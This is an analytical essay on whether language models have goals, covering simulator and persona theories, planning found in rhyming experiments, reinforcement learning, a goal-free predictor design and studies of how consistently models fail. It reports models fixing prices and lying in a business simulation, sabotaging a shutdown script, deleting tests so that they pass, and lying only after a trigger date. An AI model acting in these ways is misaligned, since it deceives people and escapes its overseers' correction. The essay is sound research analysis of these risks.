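The best defence of the view that a language model only ever predicts is that the many goals in its output belong to the characters in the text. The pseudonymous writer janus made this case in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which compares a language model to the laws of physics, since those laws produce people with goals but have no goals themselves.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave a related account in Nature in 2023, describing a chatbot's conduct as role play. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot may say it has thought of an object when it hasn't chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then returns to the same point and asks again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. On this view, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and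 each sampled token narrows the range.

Robert Kralisch, an AI safety researcher, pointed to another sign of this in an interview with Will Petillo. The quality of a chatbot's answer can depend on whether the user says please and thank you. This is natural for a system that continues a conversation in the manner it began, whereas an oracle, a neutral machine for answering questions, should give the best answer it can however one asks.

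The forum essay *No, really, it predicts next tokens* states the view most uncompromisingly: "Masks (can) have goals. The model predicts next tokens." It imagines a model that knows it will be shut off forever unless its next word is "no". The character it is playing, its "mask", would instead reply with a line from a Rick Astley song. According to the essay, the model will write the lyric and be shut off.

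A reader tried something similar with ChatGPT and GPT-4 and reported that the answer was "no" about two thirds of the time. Others replied that a character who receives a threat would usually give in, so the result fits the theory. They have a point, but it reveals a weakness in the theory. If either answer can count as what the character would say, the test can't show whether the model has an aim besides prediction.

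According to the essay, none of this makes language models safe. If the character would write text intended to take over the world, the model will write it, and that text will have real effects if it controls software. The simulator view therefore supports the no-goals argument's premise about the model, but not its conclusion about what the model can do.

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), extends the idea to present-day assistants. It argues that a base model learns to simulate many characters because it needs them to predict text. The researchers gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference, which required keeping track of what each of them wants and knows. Post-training then selects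 and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with.

This explains several odd findings. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it. The same account explains emergent misalignment, since a person who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too.

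Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in such a system, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which has its own alien aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character the model plays. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to lie, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. That character would be telling the truth when it said it didn't know, but the user would still be misled. Anyone who examined only the characters' intentions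 would miss the deception.

One experiment comes close to separating the model from its character. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's voice, which said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, with heads meaning a simple probability problem and tails a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the message from just before the result. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, the model systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Its base model gave the two results roughly equal probability.

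A pure predictor should behave like the base model here, because a coin flip doesn't depend on the next task and the Assistant isn't the one writing the text. The post-trained model did not, so it does more than predict, even outside its character's lines. This doesn't mean that a hidden agent is behind the character, since the Assistant's preferences may simply affect whatever the model writes. Outside the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 often behaves much like a base model. When researchers gave it a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the words as part of a data file and completed the file. An agent with a persistent hidden aim could in principle do the same, but nothing in that output suggests one.

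### What the objective leaves open

Scott Alexander disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argues that next-token prediction describes what shaped the network, not how the network works. He compares this to evolution, which shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction. A person can use that brain to do a maths problem without thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use it to decide on celibacy.

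His closer comparison is with how the brain learns. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when the prediction is wrong. If the theory is right, people also learn largely by predicting their next input, and we don't usually conclude from this that they have no goals.

Alexander also describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks in a page of text, a simple case of next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude uses a method nobody could have inferred from the training objective. It represents quantities such as the running character count as positions along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, rather than looking up how often a break follows the last few letters.

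This is a convincing reply to anyone who infers that a network has no internal goals because it was designed to predict. It doesn't show that the network has any, since counting characters along a curve, though surprising, is a mechanism rather than a goal.

*No, really, it predicts next tokens* argues that training would tend to remove hidden goals from base models. Training has adjusted every part of the network to improve its predictions, and a hidden goal could affect behaviour only by changing which tokens come out, which would make the predictions worse. This is a good argument against goals that conflict with prediction on text like the training text. It is much weaker against goals that help with prediction, or that affect behaviour only in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, the monk's ancestors had drives that served reproduction well in the conditions that selected for them.

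### What it takes to predict a planner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, claim that good prediction requires much more than a feel for likely words. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from the book's online supplement, imagines a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. If the question is new, a model can't recall the answer and has to work it out, which requires being able to reason about physics about as well as the professor.

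A commenter on the forum essay applied the same reasoning to goals. The commenter argued that a model that can reliably name the best move in an unfamiliar chess position must be searching through possible moves internally, and that the training loss doesn't determine what goal this search will end up pursuing, because the loss doesn't refer to the search. The essay's author replied that any such thinking belongs to the character answering the question.

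The commenter's first step has some support. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites work from 2024 that found learned look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. The second step is weaker. A predictor has to work out what a planner would do, but it can do that without adopting the planner's aims. A crime novelist can plan a murder in detail without wanting anybody dead. The ability is still worth worrying about, because the novelist would know how to commit the murder.

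Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that training for pure prediction would eventually lead a system to *steer*, their word for pushing events towards an outcome. To predict well, they argue, it would have to direct its own attention to the parts of a problem that matter. They add that the best way to predict something is often to act on the world, as a scientist does by running an experiment.

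The point about attention is plausible, but controlling one's own calculations is very different from controlling the world. The comparison with a scientist doesn't fit ordinary base-model training, because the text is fixed before training starts and the model's outputs can't change the token it has to predict. Training therefore wouldn't reward the model for acting on the world. The comparison would fit a system whose training data depended on its own earlier outputs.

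### A planned rhyme

Researchers can now look for planning inside a network, and rhyming couplets are a convenient test. A model could write the second line one word at a time and look for a rhyme when it gets to the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvisation and contrasts it with planning, where the model chooses the rhyming word in advance and writes the line to end with it.

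*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, as it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out how, the researchers built a more readable copy of the network, replacing its neurons with 30 million *features*, many of them recognisable as a particular word or rhyming sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise.

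They then altered these features in the original model to test whether they affected its output. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" instead, with lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too, because "habit" didn't need the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green", the model could end the line with "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The change had an effect only when they made it at the line break token.

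The researchers added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. One poem began with the moon casting its gentle light, and the model had originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". The line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when they added "green", and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when they added "rabbit".

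This is a small example of an internal goal. The network represented a word it had not yet written, and that representation shaped the words leading up to it. But the plan covered only a single line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which may mean either that the model doesn't always plan or that their tool misses some plans. They say the tool gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

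Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the experiment alone doesn't show that prediction training produces planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They calculated the average difference in a network's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to the network's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. In all the models this changed the rhyme. It also changed the words before the rhyme. For example, one model had followed "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but wrote "bathed in a golden light" when the rhyme was shifted. Planning was stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones, but base models also showed it.

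Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause it to write that word, and must also cause it to choose earlier words that fit. An early sign of the later word isn't enough, since a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would give early signs of every later number without planning. For example, the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun.

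In the Qwen-3 family, only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the smallest models always wrote "a". On a similar task, mid-sized models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". When the researchers switched off features such as the one for "accountant", models that had chosen "an" correctly did worse, while amplifying those features helped models that had failed.

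Couplets were harder for these models. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models reached it about 40 per cent of the time, but the words they wrote before it didn't make it any easier to reach. The models represented a rhyme in advance without building the line towards it. Maar and colleagues are more willing to credit models with planning, partly because they count it as planning if the rest of the line makes the right rhyme more likely than chance.

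Ma and Rui caution that finding information about a future word in a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it to plan. In the larger models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. Replacing that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme redirected the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma 3 27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Those two models instead use the last word of the first line when they reach the rhyme, which is more like checking a constraint than following a plan made at the line break.

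Next-token training can therefore produce models that represent an outcome and work towards it. This planning is inconsistent, lasts for only a few words, and differs between models of similar size. None of these experiments found an aim that persisted from one text to the next.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Hanna and Ameisen suggest teacher forcing as one reason planning is weak after prediction training. A model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict the noun, so its poor preparation is penalized on only one token and doesn't affect the text that follows. In reinforcement learning, a model usually has to continue from its own output, so a bad early token can lose it the whole reward.

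A made-up example shows how this changes what training selects for. Suppose that in a set of bug-fixing records, 80 per cent of programmers start by editing the file that looks suspicious, and they fix the bug 20 per cent of the time. The others start by running the tests, and they fix it 70 per cent of the time. A good predictor of these records starts with an edit 80 per cent of the time, because that is how often the programmers do.

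Suppose the model now attempts the repairs itself and is trained only on its successful attempts. Out of 100 attempts, 30 succeed, of which 16 begin with an edit and 14 begin with running the tests, so the model learns to run the tests first 47 per cent of the time. If the success rates stay the same, that share rises to 75 per cent after a second round and 91 per cent after a third. The model is learning to predict text in every round, but that text now depends on what works, so common practice has less and less influence on what it learns.

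Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a dirty joke that ends in a swear word. ChatGPT may well be able to predict that ending, but it will often steer to a different punchline because its training has discouraged swearing.

Selecting for results gives the model a design goal about outcomes, and usually a useful ascribed goal as well. It doesn't guarantee an internal goal, because a large enough collection of good habits might earn the same reward. But reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go without any human examples, so their skill at winning can't come from simulating a person.

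A base language model can already simulate people who pursue goals, and Marks and colleagues think it is usually easier for training to adapt one of those characters than to build a new kind of agent. In one comparison they cite, under 1 per cent of the features in a post-trained model were new. They accept that this could change with more reinforcement learning, especially on tasks unlike anything a human character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

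The practical effects can be observed without settling whether a language model can have goals. In a simulation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business and maximise its profits. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices, and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. The goal came from the instructions, so in one sense it wasn't the model's own, but the model chose price-fixing as a means to it. Premise 3 fails here whichever theory of mind is correct, because an agent can act against people while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it.

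### Designing a predictor with no stake in the outcome

If goals can arise from imitating people and from rewarding results, a predictor might be designed to avoid both sources. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a design. The ideal system would forecast what agents will do and what its own answers will lead to, without choosing its answers for their effects.

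One part of the proposal changes the training data. An ordinary base model learns to continue a villain's speech. The proposed predictor would instead learn from a record that a certain source contained those words on a certain date, and it would assign a separate probability to the claim that the words are true. A user could then ask how likely a drug is to work and get an estimate of that, instead of an imitation of what people write about the drug.

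The other part is a rule that the paper calls *consequence invariance*. Training may use only fixed data and fixed starting assumptions, and must never reward a predictor for what happened after someone used its predictions. Even choosing between saved versions of the network based on how their published forecasts turned out would break the rule.

The reason for such strictness is that some predictions influence what they predict. Suppose a respected system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 5 per cent chance, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5 per cent. If it publishes 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99 per cent. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected loss, on the logarithmic scale that language-model training uses, is about 0.20 for the first and 0.06 for the second. A developer who kept adjusting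 the system according to how its published forecasts turned out would therefore be training it to publish the forecast that makes the bank fail, even if the developer's only aim was accuracy.

With fixed data, that incentive disappears. The system can still answer the question "if we publish 5 per cent, how likely is the bank to fail?", because it can forecast the effects of publishing as it would those of any other action. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect. The choice about the bank remains, but someone can be held responsible for it.

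Bengio and colleagues support the design with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, among all the predictors that random initialisation could produce. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

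The case for a tiny $R$ is that serious harm would require many mutually consistent false reassurances, which random errors would almost never produce. The paper says the outward sign of intention is reliably reaching an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. To find such an outcome, a system needs some signal that it is getting closer, and under consequence invariance it gets no such signal.

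The weak point is the assumption that $C$ is small. The mathematics is simple given that assumption, but the paper argues for it without measuring $C$. The chess commenter's worry applies here because, if inner planning helps a network predict, ordinary training might favour planners even if nobody rewards consequences. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would still have to maintain a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions about harm, and that nothing in training favours that particular pattern. This is a reasonable expectation, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for a real network.

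The guarantee is also narrower than its name might suggest, because it excludes harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper specifies what converting raw text into labelled statements must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it.

This suggests that a powerful predictor without goals may be possible, which gives the no-goals argument some support. But it doesn't apply to the models people use now, because they meet neither condition. They learned by continuing human text, which includes the words of villains, and their developers then rewarded them for results.

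### Foreseeing the result without the moves

It is tempting to think that a system with goals must be less predictable than one without. Chess shows why this is too simple. Under the Elo system for rating players, the expected score against an opponent rated $d$ points higher is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}.$$

A human player's expected score against an engine rated 800 points higher is about 1 per cent, so the player can be almost certain of losing but can't say which moves the engine will win with. Anyone who could always predict the engine's next move could play that move themselves, and would then be as strong as the engine. Yudkowsky has long argued that the same is true of intelligent systems in general, because their skill at reaching an outcome lets us predict the outcome but prevents us from predicting the steps they will take.

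Whether that is reassuring depends on how much it matters how the system reaches its goal. The rules of chess limit what an engine can do to win, but a software agent has far more freedom. If we know that it aims to make the tests pass, we can expect them to pass, but it might fix the bug or delete the test that reveals it. In the business simulation, higher profits were likewise foreseeable, but price-fixing was one of many ways to get them.

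Goals can also help us predict what a system will do. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant much as we would about a person, which amounts to taking Dennett's intentional stance towards a character. If Claude dislikes answering harmful questions, for instance, we can predict that it will also object to retraining that would make it answer them. We would have no basis for that prediction if Claude had no stable preferences.

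The harder problem arises when observers are wrong about a system's goal. Anyone who knew what the game-playing agents that ran past the coin had learned could have predicted where they would go, but people who thought the coin was their goal confidently predicted the wrong behavior.

Arvan's hypothetical model that starts lying on a set date is an extreme case of the same problem, because more testing before that date would only make its users more confident. If a system has no consistent aim, engineers can count its failures in tests and expect about the same rate in similar use. But if they are mistaken about its goal, the count can be accurate for every situation they have tried and still not predict what the system will do in an important one they haven't.

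## Whether models fail consistently or erratically

If an agent deletes failing tests in every run, running it again won't help, so its developers have to change its training or block the deletion. If it deletes a test in one run, edits the wrong file in another and succeeds in the rest, a second attempt or an independent check will often be enough.

The difference between consistent and erratic failure matters more as systems become more capable. Many copies of a model with the same wrong aim would push events in the same direction and might keep looking for a way around a safeguard. Unrelated mistakes can still do great harm, but they rarely advance a common aim. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which pattern better describes current models.

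### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its *bias* is how far its average answer lies from the right one, and its *variance* is how widely its answers spread around that average. With squared distances, the two add up to the total error:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a set of questions $i$:

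$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}.$$

To apply this to a question with options A to D, we can write each pick as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is right, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always picks B has the average (0, 1, 0, 0), which is a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the target, and its picks never vary. A model that picks each option a quarter of the time has the average (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is a squared distance of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 from the target. Each of its picks is also a squared distance of 0.75 from that average.

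| Picks in 100 attempts (A is right) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 25 of each option | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |
| A 70 times, the others 10 times each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 80% |
| A 90 times, B 10 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

Pure guessing has an error-incoherence of only 50 per cent, because the average guess is a long way from the right answer. The model in the last row scores 90 per cent even though it makes the same mistake every time it is wrong. When a model gives only one wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A high score therefore means that another attempt would often succeed, even if the wrong answers are all the same.

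### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025 through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 samples for each question or task.

Two of the tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), were multiple-choice. The researchers put ten sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each, so the variance they measured includes the effects of changing the prompt as well as random sampling. They also asked the leading models for a probability for each option, so a model could divide probability among several options instead of picking one. The main results use the cross-entropy version of the decomposition, but squared distances gave a similar pattern.

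For coding, the models tried to fix 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified collection, and the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed. Error-incoherence here is the chance that a new attempt would pass a randomly chosen failed test, with each problem given equal weight.

The safety questions were about topics such as a model being disconnected or having its objectives changed. When the researchers removed the answer options, they had no fixed target for calculating bias, so they used another model to turn each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much these lists varied.

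In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser took small steps towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl that curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The transformers learned by next-token prediction from thousands of the optimiser's paths, written out as digits. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. It used greedy decoding, so the variation came from the starting points, not from sampling.

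In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, the longer half also had much higher error-incoherence, though accuracy was about the same. On a question about being disconnected, which they chose as one of the most variable, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time.

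The effect of model size was less clear. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Among the small transformers, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

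Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train in by mistake. Part of a model's bias is its departure from the training objective, and the rest is the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. The tasks in these experiments had well-defined answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about that gap.

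### Is this really incoherence?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's measure has little to do with the usual meaning of "incoherent". By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would be 99.9 per cent incoherent although it is hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post explains that the term describes what errors look like, not how often they occur.

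The new name doesn't fix a problem with comparing models of different sizes. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed Hägele's raw data and found that larger models were more consistent by most conventional measures, the opposite of the original trend. The table suggests one reason. In both versions of the measure, a model can score as more incoherent because it has improved. If a model goes from 40 to 60 per cent right on a question with one tempting wrong answer, its error-incoherence also rises from 40 to 60 per cent. With single-letter answers, the cross-entropy version would rise from about 67 to more than 99.9 per cent, because it gives almost all the weight to the most common answer.

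Variation isn't always a fault either. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random. In rock, paper, scissors, it is to choose each option with equal probability. This would matter for an agent that negotiates or competes, but it doesn't affect the science questions, which have one right answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, across 1,140 runs, tool-using agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their commands. Only the choice and order of tools predicted success.

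Graham and colleagues add that a perfectly coherent model may give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference. They cite an experiment in which models working through a series of problems often sabotaged a script that would shut them down, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Most of this resistance disappeared when other researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When researchers later offered GPT-4o a neutral option, it took that option every time.

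Error-incoherence also combines failures that need different remedies. In some runs but not others, an agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, or fail to check whether it is working on a live database. Repeating the instruction just before the decision might prevent the first failure, and requiring a check might prevent the second. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the mechanisms behind the variance.

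### Does longer reasoning scatter the answers?

Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain much of the link between length and error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues sensibly controlled for this by comparing long and short answers to the same question, but the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning causes the variation. A model that happens to start with an unpromising approach may write more and reach an unusual answer. Some questions may also have several wrong answers that only a long argument can make plausible.

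The researchers' own results give a reason to doubt that longer reasoning itself makes errors less consistent. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning were the cause, we would expect error-incoherence to rise. Long reasoning may therefore be mostly a sign that the problem is hard for the model. Operators could still use that sign to send unusually long runs to a person for review.

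*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the answers of two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning. Each model can work either way with the same parameters. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question agreed. Agreement was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on the hardest GPQA questions, it rose from 61 to 74 per cent. Althoubi also limited the comparisons to questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Nine comparisons had enough of these questions, and agreement was higher with reasoning in all nine.

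This result is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding, though the two seem to conflict. A model that alternates between the right answer and one particular wrong answer has high error-incoherence, even though its wrong answers are always the same. Althoubi also compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter.

### Stronger systems and hidden aims

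The LessWrong essay accepts that error-incoherence rises with task length but rejects any forecast about superhuman AI based on that finding. The smallest transformers missed the minimum of the bowl-shaped function because they weren't capable enough to reach it, so their bias isn't evidence of wrong aims. Hägele and colleagues also argue that optimisers are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. The essay replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet developers built those by training for them. The researcher who suggested the new name agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

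Some trends in small models, such as the smooth fall in training loss, have continued in much larger ones. But the effect of size on error-incoherence is mixed even among the models in this paper, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, gives a better reason to take the results seriously. A highly capable system with the wrong goal should usually know the best way to pursue it and rarely have a reason to do anything else, so its failures should be consistent. The game-playing agents that ran past the coin failed this way. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system is confused rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. Johnston thinks a fair summary would call this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems right.

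Under Hägele and colleagues' framework, a consistent schemer would have high bias, because it would keep reaching an outcome that its developers didn't want. But the scheming would show up as bias only if it affected the outcomes that researchers measure. A model like Arvan's, which lies only after a set date, would make only ordinary mistakes in tests before that date, and those errors could be almost entirely variance.

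### Evidence from newer models

Later studies show how more recent models fail, but they use different measures, so they don't directly replicate the Hot Mess experiments. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers selected them partly because at least one model had failed them.

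The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt. The researchers also estimated how often a model would succeed in all 16 attempts at a group of four prompts, with four attempts at each prompt. The average for these five models was 85.8 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 97 per cent chance of success, the figure would be about 61 per cent, so the failures must cluster on particular prompts. Yet each of these models could get at least one of the 16 attempts right in every group, so none was completely unable to do that kind of task.

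Errors can be even more consistent in visual tasks. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 had to follow a path through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence between 42 and 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain that much agreement.

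Graham and colleagues looked for contradictions in open-ended answers. They wrote 175 short questions that were clear and either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, and sampled 20 replies to each. Another model then sorted the replies into groups that no single speaker could sincerely combine. If a share $p_k$ of the replies falls into group $k$, the effective number of positions is

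$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

A model's score on a question is 1 if all its replies are compatible and 2 if they divide evenly between two positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. Each model took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. The researchers designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, so these results don't prove that the models are coherent in general.

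Models with narrow fine-tuning did much worse. When Graham and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities. A model with emergent misalignment that gives malicious answers 20 per cent of the time might have a stable malicious character that it sometimes hides, or it might switch between characters. The second seems to fit this model better. The insecure-code model also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics, so general damage from the fine-tuning may account for some of the inconsistency.

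### Averaging and voting

If a model's errors vary, combining several attempts should help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts $E$, while the bias stayed the same:

$$\text{Error}_E = \text{Bias}^2 + \frac{\text{Variance}}{E}.$$

Suppose a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8. Averaging eight attempts reduces the variance to 0.1 and the total error from 1 to 0.3. Averaging 32 reduces the error to 0.225, but no number of attempts can bring it below the squared bias of 0.2. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent can't send a payment many times and average the results.

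For questions with a definite answer, people more often take a majority vote among the model's answers. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that voting helps if the model's most common answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote will be right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 votes and 98 per cent with 101. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures fall to 25 and 2 per cent.

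On hard questions, majority voting over a model's sampled answers often makes a correct result less likely. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small, older models 64 times on each of 198 difficult science questions. Voting reduced the chance of a correct result on 57 per cent of the questions for one model and 66 per cent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 per cent and from 27 to 31 per cent, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger.

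Giving confident answers more weight doesn't seem to fix this. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing so with eight models on five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Written reasoning helped more. Turning it on reduced the share of questions that the Qwen3 models got right less than half the time by an average factor of 2.7.

Variance is the more manageable part of a model's error because an operator can estimate it by running the model repeatedly, without knowing the right answers. Measuring bias requires the right answers or some other outside check, because rerunning the model doesn't reveal an error it makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and with greedy decoding. Althoubi reports that a standard detector, which looks for disagreement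 between answers, scored 0.88 at picking out errors when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when they were consistent. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries about a related problem, in which a model's answers drift away from the facts after it passes its initial checks but remain consistent with one another. Kinne, who founded a company that offers a method for detecting such drift, argues that a bias-variance analysis can't detect it. That claim is too strong, because the drift would appear as bias if someone kept testing the model against up-to-date answers. But anyone who checks a model once and then monitors only whether its outputs agree would miss it.

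## Estimating a model's behaviour in use from tests

Before releasing a model, developers run it on thousands of test prompts and count its failures. They want to know how often it will fail in use, where people may send it billions of prompts a day. Randomness in the model's output is one of the smaller difficulties in forecasting this, although the no-guarantee argument implies that it rules out any such forecast.

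### Failure rates and the rule of three

Suppose a company tests its refund agent on 10,000 claims, and the agent wrongly denies 200 of them, or 2 per cent. If the tests are a random sample of real claims, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent. The company should then expect about 20,000 wrong denials in a million real claims. That figure could be off by about 2,700 either way because the true rate is uncertain. Chance variation in the million outcomes adds only about 270, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over so many cases.

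This forecast needs stable conditions, but not repeatable output. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, a closely related rule requires independent tests with only two possible outcomes and a constant chance of failure. For a language model, this means the test prompts must resemble those in use, and the model and its tools must stay the same. Whoever marks the replies must also recognise a failure.

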